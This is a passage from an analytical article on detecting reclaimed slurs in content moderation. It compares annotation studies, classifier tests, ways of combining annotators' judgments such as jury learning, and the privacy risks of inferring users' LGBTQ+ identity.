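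They also removed 88 posts for which one annotator answered 0 and the other 1. This makes it easier to score a classifier, since each remaining post has a fairly clear answer. But two members of the community flatly disagreed on each removed post, so anyone who trains or tests on the rest will see more agreement within the community than the annotators showed.

### How much of the gap comes from the guideline?

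Part of the gap between 15.5% and 82.4% comes from the definition of harm that annotators had to apply, so the gap is not a pure measure of how much the speaker matters to this community. Nine of the definition's eleven clauses cover only out-group authors. The other two, on fear of injury and oppressive systems, are also the only ones that apply to insiders in the SLAyiNG guideline, so here too an annotator might have to mark an insult between insiders as harmless.

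The choice of posts probably widens the gap too. In one template, the writer says that not all members of a group do coding and that "some of us are actually really dumb". The word "us" places the writer in the group, so an annotator who has to assume an out-group author must imagine someone who is lying, joking or quoting. Both annotators thought that 464 posts, out of at most 872 combinations of template and slur, implied an in-group author.

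Chance and colleagues' question about reporting posts as hate speech had no such clauses, so it gives a rough check. Annotators still tended to be more lenient towards in-group authors when the post contained the f-word or the n-word, but not when it contained the b-word. Annotators agreed far less in that study, probably in part because they had no shared definition of harm. But the results suggest that the speaker's group matters for some slurs even when the guideline doesn't say it should.

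Asking annotators to suppose that the author is in-group also caused problems in that study. Annotators said there were many posts in which they couldn't imagine a reclaimed use. And 25 of the 300 posts contained more than one of the three slurs, so "suppose the author is in-group" doesn't specify which group. A straight Black man, for example, belongs to the group that the n-word targets but not to the one the f-word targets. A scheme that asks for judgments based on an assumed identity should therefore name the group and let annotators say when the text makes the assumption implausible.

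### Telling the model as well

If annotators change their judgment when they learn who is speaking, a classifier needs the same information. Dorn and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral on the posts in QueerReclaimLex. One prompt gave only the definition of harm and the post. A second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." A third also included four worked examples with explanations.

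They scored the models by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags. F1 is 1 if both are perfect and low if either is low.

For in-group authors, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39 when the prompt stated the author's group, and to 0.47 with the worked examples. Llama 2's score barely changed until the examples raised it to 0.53. Mistral did worst with the examples. On posts whose text implied an in-group author, no model exceeded 0.24 with any prompt. This is surprising, since these posts should be the easiest to recognise as in-group speech.

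The published recall figures for these 464 posts are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so probably only about 15 of the posts were harmful. With so few harmful posts, even a modest number of wrongly flagged posts makes F1 very low. Mistral's score of 0.24, with identity and examples, corresponds to finding 5 of the 15 harmful posts and wrongly flagging about 20 of the other 449. GPT-3.5's score of 0.10, with the basic prompt, corresponds to finding 14 and wrongly flagging about 250. Both scores are low, but a queer user would much rather face about 20 wrong removals than 250.

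Context did make the models rely less on the slur itself. With the basic prompt, differences between the eight terms explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, and this share fell as the prompts gave more information. These differences explained 5% or less of the variation in the annotators' verdicts. The models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful as history and as a guide to designing a test.

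### Describing the situation

A speaker's group is only one part of the context. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, describe the situation, the speaker and the listener in ordinary words. "Your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, and an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague. For each statement in its context, a frame then explains seven things:

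- what the speaker intended
- which group the statement targets
- who has power over whom
- what the statement implies
- how the target may feel
- what the target may conclude or do
- what kind of offence it is, if any.

GPT-3.5 wrote most of this material, about 32,000 frames in all, and people checked samples. For a harder test, the researchers took statements from a website that collects microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 invent one offensive and one harmless context for each. They kept 172 statements for which three annotators agreed that changing the context changed whether the statement was offensive.

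A program that labeled everything offensive would have scored 50% on this test. GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% because it labeled almost everything offensive. The best model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the frames scored 71.4%. A smaller version scored 66.5% with the context and 50% when the researchers trained and tested it without the context. This is good evidence that a short description of the situation can help a model, at least one trained on such descriptions.

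Reclaimed slurs may be harder to judge than the statements in the test, which were mostly compliments, advice and criticism. The descriptions were also invented to fit the statements, whereas a developer with a real tweet would have to find out the facts. Zhou and colleagues add that a label such as "a Black woman" risks treating everyone in a group as having the same qualities and experiences. A guideline could reduce this risk by describing the people's relationship, as in "two friends who both call themselves f-words", instead of listing their demographics.

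*Words Like Knives* (2025) goes further by adding backstories about the relationship between two people to help models judge conflict between them. An annotator would need the same kind of information about Sam's oldest friend. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues more generally that detecting toxicity reliably requires modelling how people in a particular setting interpret what someone says, because bad words in isolation are not enough.

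### Do newer models do better?

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected. Four were general language models, such as GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In a fuller prompt, they defined both terms and told the model to assume that the post's author belonged to the group.

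The models' agreement with the annotators' majority verdict was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. The fuller prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Even with it, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", which would have been right about 59% of the time.

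The comparison between the two prompts is a bit unfair to the basic one, because the annotators assumed an in-group author when they answered this question, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to do the same. The fuller prompt also added definitions and an assumed author together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped. Testing each addition alone would be an easy way to find out.

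Although the audit appeared in November 2026, its general models date from 2024 or earlier. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models available in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. On a standard set of hate speech test sentences, all four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. Most of the apparent difference in false alarms between groups came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. The prompts did not identify the speaker, so the study does not show how much doing so would have helped.

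Models may also react to the speaker's group for the wrong reasons. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five models identical jokes and swapped the speaker and the listener. In one test, the models rated the intentions behind jokes unrelated to anyone's identity, from −1 (benign) to 1 (malicious). Claude 3.5 Haiku's average rating was 0.47 higher when a white person told the joke to a Black person than when the roles were reversed, and GPT-4o's was 0.20 higher.

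Kim and colleagues start from the principle that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as race, shouldn't change a model's output. This works for jokes unrelated to identity but would be a mistake for reclaimed slurs, because a model that always gave the same verdict for Sam's boyfriend and the straight neighbour would misjudge one of them. So a developer who states the speaker's group should test that the verdict changes with the speaker for the party message but not for a joke about the weather.

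### Guessing who is LGBTQ+

Platforms rarely know who is speaking, but a developer could try to guess. The classifier that Tedeschini and Fasulo built for MultiPRIDE shows how this might work.

The researchers first gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, each tweet and its writer's biography. They asked it to decide whether the writer belonged to the LGBT community, based on writing style, content and anything else it considered relevant. It answered yes for about 40% of the Italian writers and 41% of the Spanish ones. The researchers then trained a smaller program, the user encoder, to reproduce these answers. A second program focused on whether the slur was reclaimed, and a final step learned how much weight to give each program for each tweet.

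The extra step didn't help. In development tests, average F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier that also received the biographies. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In one of its alarming errors, the system classed a tweet as reclaimed even though the writer hoped that the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about the user may have outweighed the obviously hostile text, though they couldn't confirm this.

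The case for such a system is that biographies are already public and many people mention their identity there because they want others to know it. A moderator who reads a profile before judging a post also infers something about the author, and most people would call that careful moderation. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent. They used the guesses only to train the classifier and didn't report results about individual users. On the project page, they say they don't endorse using the system to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity.

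But the first step does ask a model to identify LGBTQ+ people, and a platform that copied it could keep the answers. Unlike a moderator reading one profile, a program can go through every account overnight and produce a list that an employer, a government or a hacker could later use for a different purpose. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can harm people who conceal their identity for safety. Zhou and colleagues likewise declined to infer the demographics of authors and readers, citing ethical reasons.

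Mistakes would also be common. Suppose that 10% of a platform's million users are LGBTQ+, and that a program classifies 75% of people in each group correctly. That is about how often the Italian user encoder matched the language model's labels, which may be wrong. The program would correctly identify 75,000 LGBTQ+ users, miss 25,000 and wrongly label 225,000 others. Three-quarters of the people on the resulting list would be there by mistake, and in a country hostile to LGBTQ+ people, that could be dangerous for them too.

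Refusing to build such a list doesn't completely prevent a model from inferring who is speaking. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing consistently influenced language models' answers about medicine, law, salaries and other subjects. A moderation model may react to similar cues even if nobody designed it to. Still, an unwanted influence that a developer can test for is less dangerous than a database of names. Since the guesses didn't improve the classifier, the privacy objection seems decisive.

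### Using the two verdicts without a guess

A platform can make some use of assumed verdicts without classifying any individual. If a post is harmful from either kind of author, or harmless from either, nobody needs to know who wrote it. For the remaining posts, the platform could weight the two verdicts by p, the share of in-group members among the people who would plausibly write such a post in that place:

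expected harm = p × (harm if in-group) + (1 − p) × (harm if out-group)

Suppose the birthday message has a harm score of 0.1 from a gay author and 0.8 from a straight one. On a gay choir's forum, the probability p that the author is gay might be 0.9, which makes the expected harm 0.17. On a general site where p is 0.05, the expected harm is about 0.77. A platform with a threshold of 0.7 would leave the message up on the choir's forum and remove it from the general site.

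This is crude because it protects a straight intruder in the choir's forum and penalises a gay man who jokes with a friend somewhere else. The platform would also have to estimate p, perhaps from an anonymous survey. For posts like these, Chance and Chang recommend human review instead of an automatic decision. A reviewer can at least read the thread, but a large platform would have to pay many reviewers.

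### False claims and voluntary disclosure

The alternative to guessing is to let people say who they are, but some will lie. If a rainbow flag in a biography made a classifier more lenient, people who post abuse would have a reason to add one. The tweet about the coronavirus suggests that a system can be too lenient even when nobody is trying to game it.

How much someone gains by falsely claiming to belong to the group depends on the guideline. Under QueerReclaimLex's definition, membership excuses most pejorative uses of a slur, so a convincing lie would be very useful. Under a guideline that also counts contempt between insiders as harmful, the lie helps only with posts that would be acceptable from a real member, which is a much smaller failure than excusing abuse.

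Disclosure works best if people can choose when to make it. A platform could let someone appealing a removal explain that they were using a word for their own group, show the explanation only to the reviewer, and delete it after the decision. The platform would then keep no permanent record of the person's sexuality or race, and Sam's oldest friend would also have a chance to explain the relationship.

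Researchers can also collect training data from people who report their own identity. Sap and colleagues used an existing set of 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their race and given their Twitter names. A project on reclaimed slurs could ask volunteers to contribute their own posts and say which group they belong to, whom they were addressing and how they meant the word. The volunteers should be able to withdraw their posts later, and the researchers shouldn't publish account names.

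Such a collection would be skewed, since people who conceal their identity are unlikely to volunteer and few people will donate abuse they wrote themselves. Of the 4,132 participants in the Twitter survey, 3,184 were white and only 374 were African American. Disclosure also burdens the people moderation already treats unfairly, because a gay man would have to explain his jokes while a straight man wouldn't. A platform therefore shouldn't treat silence as evidence that someone is an outsider. It should record the writer's identity as "unknown" and keep both verdicts.

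## Choosing annotators and combining their judgments

A developer who keeps both verdicts still has to decide whose verdicts to collect. Members of the group that the slur targets are the obvious choice, since they are likely to know how the group uses it, and the evidence mostly supports asking them. But they often disagree with each other about a post, so the developer also needs a way to combine their answers.

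### Does an annotator's identity change the label?

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments from the platform Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

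On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.99 times the African American pool's, where 1 means no difference. The gap with the African American pool wasn't statistically significant. The ratios were 0.91 and 0.94 for identity attacks, and they were much lower only for threats, at 0.82 and 0.71.

These averages hide large disagreements about particular comments, because the disagreements run in both directions and largely cancel out. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did.

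The LGBTQ pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and the African American pool's differed by that much for almost the same share. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because two control pools of five people would also sometimes differ by a point.

Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a set of hate speech test sentences. They measured how well each classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The LGBTQ raters' classifier scored 0.79, the control raters' 0.75 and the African American raters' 0.71. The LGBTQ raters' classifier was also better than the control at recognising harmless comments that contained "queer", while the African American raters' classifier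 was worse. So a developer who pools "minority annotators" can't assume they understand each other's words.

### Attitudes and individual differences

An annotator's beliefs can predict their ratings better than their group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5, on average). This difference of 0.3 standard deviations explains about 1% of the variance in annotators' average ratings, given that 13% of the sample was Black. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the same posts as less offensive, and this correlation of −0.51 explains about 26% of the variance.

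That comparison slightly favors the attitude scale, because the scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will naturally see less racism in a post. The difference is large even so.

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, some of which contained slurs. When posts in African American English contained the n-word ending in "-a", conservative annotators rated them as more racist than liberal annotators did. The annotators' race had no detectable effect on how they rated posts in the dialect, with or without the slur. A developer who had recruited by race alone would have missed the difference between conservative and liberal annotators.

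Across newer studies, broad demographic categories predict little on average. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, using a statistical method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect alone. The combination of annotator and text mattered more. In a third dataset, for example, women tended to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Because the method is conservative, a trait it excluded may still have a small effect. But the results suggest spending money on in-group annotators where it will make a difference, and Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds label posts that contain slurs against women.

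This is compatible with *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026), which asked a different question and found that gender and race consistently helped to explain disagreement in four datasets. The paper looked for comments whose ratings had two separate peaks, then checked whether dividing the annotators by a trait separated the peaks. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, gender explains both disagreements, but the two differences cancel out in the average rating. The same cancelling kept Goyal and colleagues' ratios close to 1.

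In the datasets with only about five annotators per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments whose disagreement didn't fit any possible grouping of the annotators. They estimate that a study needs no more than 20 annotators per comment to link disagreement to groups reliably, which is still several times the number most developers pay for.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) attributes 8% of the variance in sexism labels for English and Spanish tweets to annotator demographics, but that figure is the model's residual variance and doesn't measure demographics. The model gives variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language, and a model of this type also assumes a fixed residual variance of about 3.29. Tweets, annotators and language together make up 92.3%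 of the total, which is exactly the share the paper attributes to differences between tweets, and the residual makes up the other 8%. On the same numbers, differences between individual annotators account for about 13%. Whether an annotator was a man or a woman made no significant difference, even though the labels were for sexism.

None of these studies focused on reclaimed slurs, for which group membership might matter more. *ModelCitizens* (2025) comes closer, because it compares in-group and out-group ratings of content about particular groups. Out-group annotators rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group annotators did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. Moderation based on out-group labels would therefore tend to remove too much content about some groups and too little about others, at least by those groups' own standards.

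### Twenty-one annotators and three slurs

Chance and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs directly and used only in-group annotators. They advertised through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Fifty-four people completed a screening survey, and 21 of them finished the task. Each labelled 100 posts containing one of the three slurs and received a $45 gift card. The table shows the seven questions and Krippendorff's alpha for each.

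| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in-group, is the use pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| In what context does the slur appear (quotation, sarcasm and so on)? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
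| If the author is in-group, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If the author is out-group, should it report the post? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement between annotators never exceeded an alpha of 0.33. It was highest on whether a use was derogatory, which annotators judged without assuming anything about the author. Agreement on the type of reclamation was among the lowest, with alphas from 0.05 to 0.18. Annotators unanimously chose the same type for only 3% to 7% of posts, and that choice was almost always "neither". They never unanimously labeled a use as pride reclamation or as insular.

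Some annotators said they couldn't easily tell the two types apart, so the categories may have caused some of the disagreement. But merging the two types into a single "reclaimed" label raised alpha only to 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and lowered it for the n-word. So most of the disagreement was about whether the word was reclaimed at all.

The annotators did share a general tendency to be more lenient towards insiders. Here are the shares of answers in favour of reporting a post:

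| Slur | In-group author | Out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% |
| B-word | 41% | 56% |
| N-word | 24% | 54% |

Chance and colleagues describe the b-word as an exception to this leniency, but the full counts still show a gap for it, though a smaller one than for the others. The annotators could all tend to be lenient and still have low alphas, because they were lenient about different posts.

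The instructions encouraged this with a descriptive guideline, which told annotators to answer from their own lived experience and not as representatives of their communities.

### What the interviews add

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, whose accounts suggest why people in one group judge the same word differently. A trans annotator who labelled the f-word posts had not reclaimed the word and thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. The study counted this person as in-group, although they were an outsider by their own definition. A pool of "LGBTQ+ annotators" can therefore include people who don't consider themselves members of the group that reclaimed the word.

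Upbringing also affected how annotators perceived these words. One annotator said that the English f-word sounded more "chic" than slurs in their native language, where the words reflected class and caste. Another, who grew up in Nigeria, had heard the f-word there more often than the n-word. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it as a misogynistic insult and encountered reclaimed uses later, through college, social media and new communities. They also said that older speakers used the word mostly as an insult.

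Some annotators ran into simpler problems, such as a few posts in which the b-word meant a dog or the f-word meant a cigarette. One b-word annotator didn't feel comfortable judging posts that mentioned groups she didn't belong to. Annotators left almost 12% of the required b-word answers blank, compared with less than 1% for the n-word.

### How close was Perspective?

Chance and colleagues also compared their annotators with Perspective API. For each post they took the share of annotators who wanted it reported and subtracted Perspective's identity-attack score, then averaged the sizes of these gaps:

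| Assumed author | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Out-group | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The n-word has both the largest gap, 0.42 for in-group posts, and the smallest, 0.14 for outsiders' posts. The smaller gap doesn't mean that Perspective could tell which outsiders' posts were hateful. The six annotators agreed no better than chance on this question, and 54% of their answers were "report". If six people answered at random with that probability, a program that gave every post a score of 0.54 would still have an average gap of about 0.16. Perspective did no better than a program that only checked for the n-word might have done. The in-group gap is much too large for random answers to explain.

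### How far to trust the study

The samples are small and not random. People who work in or around AI and belong to professional networks are not typical of the communities they come from, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they are. The annotators received no training. Some spoke English as a second language, and the study didn't control for this.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many people labelled each slur. One passage gives nine annotators for the f-word and six for the b-word, but the results give the reverse. Both give six for the n-word. The figures in the results are probably right because they match the label counts.

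These limits make it risky to apply the percentages to Black or LGBTQ+ people in general. They matter less for the main finding, because if people with similar educations and professional interests disagree this much, a more varied sample would probably not agree more.

### Why did an earlier study find so much agreement?

For QueerReclaimLex, the dataset of tweets with interchangeable slurs, Dorn and colleagues reported kappas of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors. The difference between the two studies is surprising because both recruited through Queer in AI and asked for two judgments on each post.

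Part of the difference comes from the statistics. Those kappas are too high to be ordinary kappas, so raw agreement is a fairer comparison, and one can calculate it for the newer study. For the n-word with an in-group author, 24% of answers were "report", so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.36. An alpha of 0.17 then implies observed disagreement of 0.83 × 0.36, or about 0.30, and raw agreement of about 70%. The same calculation for the other slurs gives the ranges below.

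| | Dorn and colleagues | Chance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the post harmful, by a definition with eleven clauses? | Would you want a model to report it as hate speech? |
| Posts | 109 tweet templates, each with eight terms | 100 different posts per slur |
| Annotators per post | Two | Six or nine |
| Posts removed for disagreement | 88 | None reported |
| Raw agreement, in-group author | 83% | About 61% to 70% |
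| Raw agreement, out-group author | 69.5% | About 47% to 63% |
| Published kappa or alpha, in-group author | 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Published kappa or alpha, out-group author | 0.60 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

The studies now look much more similar. One can also estimate an alpha for QueerReclaimLex. If both annotators had called 15.5% of posts harmful for an in-group author and the rest harmless, 83% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.35. If they had also used the "uncertain" option for a tenth of the posts, alpha would be about 0.59. Similar assumptions for out-group authors give an alpha between about −0.05 and 0.25, almost the same range as in the newer study. These estimates are rough because the paper doesn't give each annotator's mix of answers, but they suggest that the two groups of annotators may have agreed about equally well on out-group authors and differed mainly in how they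 judged in-group authors.

The definition of harm could explain much of that difference. Most clauses of the definition in QueerReclaimLex apply only to outsiders, so annotators who followed the guideline would mark most in-group posts as harmless and agree with each other. Chance and colleagues gave annotators no such rule.

The posts also differed: Dorn and colleagues chose tweets in which the slur looked non-derogatory, while Chance and colleagues mixed new tweets with examples from hate speech datasets. This difference could explain the lower alpha for the mixed posts only if many of them were hard to interpret, because a mixture of obvious abuse and obvious banter would normally raise alpha. Reusing each template eight times may also have raised agreement in QueerReclaimLex, because an annotator who has decided how to read a sentence will probably read it the same way with a different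 slur.

Removing posts with opposite answers may have raised the published figures, but Dorn and colleagues don't say whether they measured agreement before or after doing so. If they measured it afterwards, agreement on the full set could have been as low as about 75% for in-group authors and 62% for out-group authors.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. A researcher could separate them by giving one group of annotators both sets of posts and randomly assigning each person one of the two questions. If agreement varied with the question, the definition would be responsible, and if it varied with the set of posts, the selection of posts would be responsible. Dorn and colleagues have published their dataset, so if it includes the individual answers, anyone could calculate an ordinary alpha for it without recruiting new annotators.

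### Drawing five annotators at random

Most developers don't recruit by group at all. Suppose that 7% of a developer's annotators are LGBTQ+ and that five annotators, drawn at random, label each post. The chance that at least three of the five are LGBTQ+ is:

10 × 0.07³ × 0.93² + 5 × 0.07⁴ × 0.93 + 0.07⁵ ≈ 0.003

An in-group majority therefore occurs for about 0.3% of posts. For 70% of posts, none of the five annotators is LGBTQ+. Hiring more annotators in the same way makes an in-group majority even rarer. With nine per post, it occurs for about 0.02% of posts. Majority default arises in labelling this way, without anyone intending to exclude a community.

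How much this matters depends on how differently the groups judge. Take a post with a reclaimed slur, and suppose that each LGBTQ+ annotator has an 80% chance of calling it harmless and each other annotator a 30% chance. Under majority vote, the choice of annotators has a large effect on the label:

| Who labels the post | Chance that the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|
| Five out-group annotators | 16% |
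| Five drawn from a pool that is 7% in-group | 21% |
| The same five, with in-group votes weighted up | 35% |
| Five drawn from a pool that is half in-group | 59% |
| Five in-group annotators | 94% |

The weighting in the third row gives the in-group half of the total vote across all posts, so each in-group vote counts about 13 times as much as an out-group vote. This doesn't change the labels of the 70% of posts that no in-group annotator saw. When a panel includes one in-group annotator, that person outvotes the other four, so the label depends on which LGBTQ+ person happened to be on the panel. Weighting works much better in opinion polls, where a pollster wants one average for a population rather than a separate answer for every post.

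A balanced pool avoids both problems, but whoever uses one should justify giving each group equal weight. It's hard to see why straight people should have half the say on whether a gay man's joke insults gay men. They have a better claim to an equal say when the question is whether bystanders want to see the word.

In-group annotators are the natural choice for judging what a reclaimed word means, but they have to read abuse aimed at their own group. Goyal and colleagues limited this burden by drawing only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6, and by giving raters a chatroom for support. An outside company recruited the raters and kept their identities from the researchers. A developer can also give in-group annotators only the posts that contain a slur or an identity term, and let anyone label the rest.

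### When the in-group is split

All these remedies assume that the in-group has a shared view that the label can reflect. If each in-group annotator has a 60% chance of calling the post harmless, a majority vote of five will label it "harmless" 68% of the time. Two such panels from the same community would give opposite labels 43% of the time.

More annotators would make the label stable. With 101, it would be "harmless" about 98% of the time. But the 40% who consider the post harmful would then disappear from the data almost every time, just as LGBTQ+ annotators disappeared from the random panels. Better recruitment can stop outsiders from outvoting a community, but it can't resolve disagreement within that community.

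A developer can at least find out why annotators disagree. Before the task, Chance and colleagues asked each annotator whether they used the slur, and whether other members of the group and outsiders should use it. Answers like these are probably more useful than another demographic category, since the earlier studies found that attitudes often predicted labels better than identity did. If the 40% were people who think nobody should say the word, the developer would know that they were objecting to the word and not misreading the post.

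### Label distributions

The simplest alternative to majority vote is to keep the proportions. If three of five annotators call a post harmful, its label is 0.6 instead of "harmful". The developer then trains the classifier to predict that proportion, usually by minimising cross-entropy:

loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the proportion of annotators who applied the label, and q is the classifier's predicted probability of that label. If p is 0.6, a prediction of 0.55 has a loss of about 0.68 and a prediction of 0.95 has a loss of about 1.23. Majority vote would treat both predictions as correct, but cross-entropy penalises a confident prediction on a post that divided annotators.

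Researchers have compared such methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements, in which systems compete to predict disagreement among annotators. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the 2021 edition included only one subjective task, recognising humour in English. The 2023 edition addressed this and scored systems by both cross-entropy and F1. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) concludes that researchers still need to work out how best to evaluate systems when people frequently disagree, and whether it helps to model individual annotators or groups. The third edition, in 2025, broadened the task again but attracted fewer participants. The competitions haven't given developers a settled method.

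For reclaimed slurs, a distribution of labels has two weaknesses. It is only as representative as the annotators, so if 7% of the pool is in-group, it mostly reflects out-group opinion. Also, a value of 0.5 could mean that the in-group and the out-group disagree, or that both groups are evenly split. Storing a separate distribution for each group fixes the second problem, but each group then needs enough annotators. With five annotators, a true proportion of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the stored label could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. With 20, the standard error is about 0.11.

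### Models of individual annotators

A developer can instead train a model to predict what each annotator would say. The developer keeps every answer in the training data, with an identifier for the person who gave it. The model receives a post and an identifier, and learns both what posts tend to have in common and how each person's answers differ from the average. For a new post, it predicts an answer for every annotator, including those who never saw it. The developer can then look at the predictions for any group of annotators.

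This helps with the 70% of posts that no LGBTQ+ annotator labelled, because the model can estimate what the LGBTQ+ annotators would have said. But it needs enough examples from each person to learn their habits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes models that use annotators' age, race, sexuality and other traits. To get reliable data, the study dropped everyone who had labelled fewer than 20 texts. In a small community, this kind of rule could remove many of the people a developer most wants to hear from.

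Using traits in place of identifiers needs fewer labels per person, but it assumes that people with the same traits judge alike. Maurer and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether traits improve predictions. Asking a language model to answer as an annotator needs even fewer human labels. Mohammadi and colleagues told four models, including GPT-4o, to answer as someone of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and the models usually matched the human labels no better than without the persona. Newer models may imitate annotators more convincingly, but no single answer can represent what "a lesbian aged 23 to 45" thinks of a reclaimed slur, because lesbians of that age disagree about it.

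### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turn these predictions into a verdict and make the developer say openly whose opinions count. The process has four steps:

1. The developer collects labels from people in different groups and keeps each person's answers.
2. The developer decides who should sit on the jury. For a post with a slur for lesbians, this might be eight lesbians, two other LGBTQ+ people and two people from outside the community.
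3. A model of each annotator predicts how that person would judge the post. The system repeatedly fills the seats with different annotators who fit the description, and predicts each juror's answer.
4. The system averages the answers within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It also shows how the jurors were divided.

For example, if three juries had average harm scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the verdict would be 0.3, and one unusual jury wouldn't change it much.

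The main advantage is that the developer has to take the second step deliberately. Under majority vote, the make-up of the labour market determines who has the most influence. Here the developer has to write down a choice such as "eight lesbians", which others can then dispute. The developer can also change the seats without collecting new labels, for example to include more older people when generations disagree about a word.

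But the jurors are simulations based on real annotators. If the dataset contains only three lesbian annotators, every simulated lesbian juror is based on those three people, however many seats the developer gives to lesbians. A model trained on an annotator's labels for posts shown without context will also reproduce that annotator's guesses about who was speaking. And when the jurors are evenly divided, the verdict is near 0.5, and someone still has to turn that into a decision.

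### A platform still has to decide

The obvious objection to keeping disagreement is that a moderator must either leave a post up or remove it, however divided the annotators are. Users also need predictable rules, and a company that talks about "multiple perspectives" may just be avoiding responsibility for a hard choice.

The objection is right that someone has to choose, but the choice doesn't have to happen during labelling. Let h be the share of the relevant community who consider a post harmful. If the platform wants to minimise the total cost of its mistakes by that community's standards, it should remove the post when:

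h × (cost of leaving it up) > (1 − h) × (cost of removing it)

If the platform treats removing a harmless post as three times as bad as leaving up a harmful one, it should remove posts only when h is above 0.75. If those weights are reversed, the threshold is 0.25. A post that 40% of the community considers harmful would stay up under the first policy and come down under the second.

Majority vote is also a decision rule, with a threshold of 0.5. That threshold makes sense only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and majority vote sets it before anyone has asked whether they are. Once the developer discards the individual answers, nobody can apply a different threshold without paying for the labels again. Saving the answers lets a platform set a high threshold for deleting a post, a lower one for sending it to a human reviewer, and an even lower one for keeping it out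 of strangers' recommendations. If the platform publishes this policy, users can predict its results as well as they can predict those of a majority vote.

Some platforms let users choose how much toxicity they see or filter particular words, which allows for different preferences within a community. But in a user study that Chance and colleagues cite, a participant objected that a simple on-off setting for the n-word made no sense for African Americans who use the word among themselves. Turning the filter on would hide their friends' posts, and turning it off would let the abuse through. A setting based on saved in-group labels could be more selective, though users would still have to do some of the moderation themselves.

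## Testing whether a classifier recognises reclaimed uses

After training a classifier on the annotators' combined judgments, developers have to test it on posts that weren't in its training data. Overall accuracy is misleading when reclaimed uses are rare, so a useful test measures both the share of reclaimed uses the classifier wrongly flags and the share of derogatory uses it misses.

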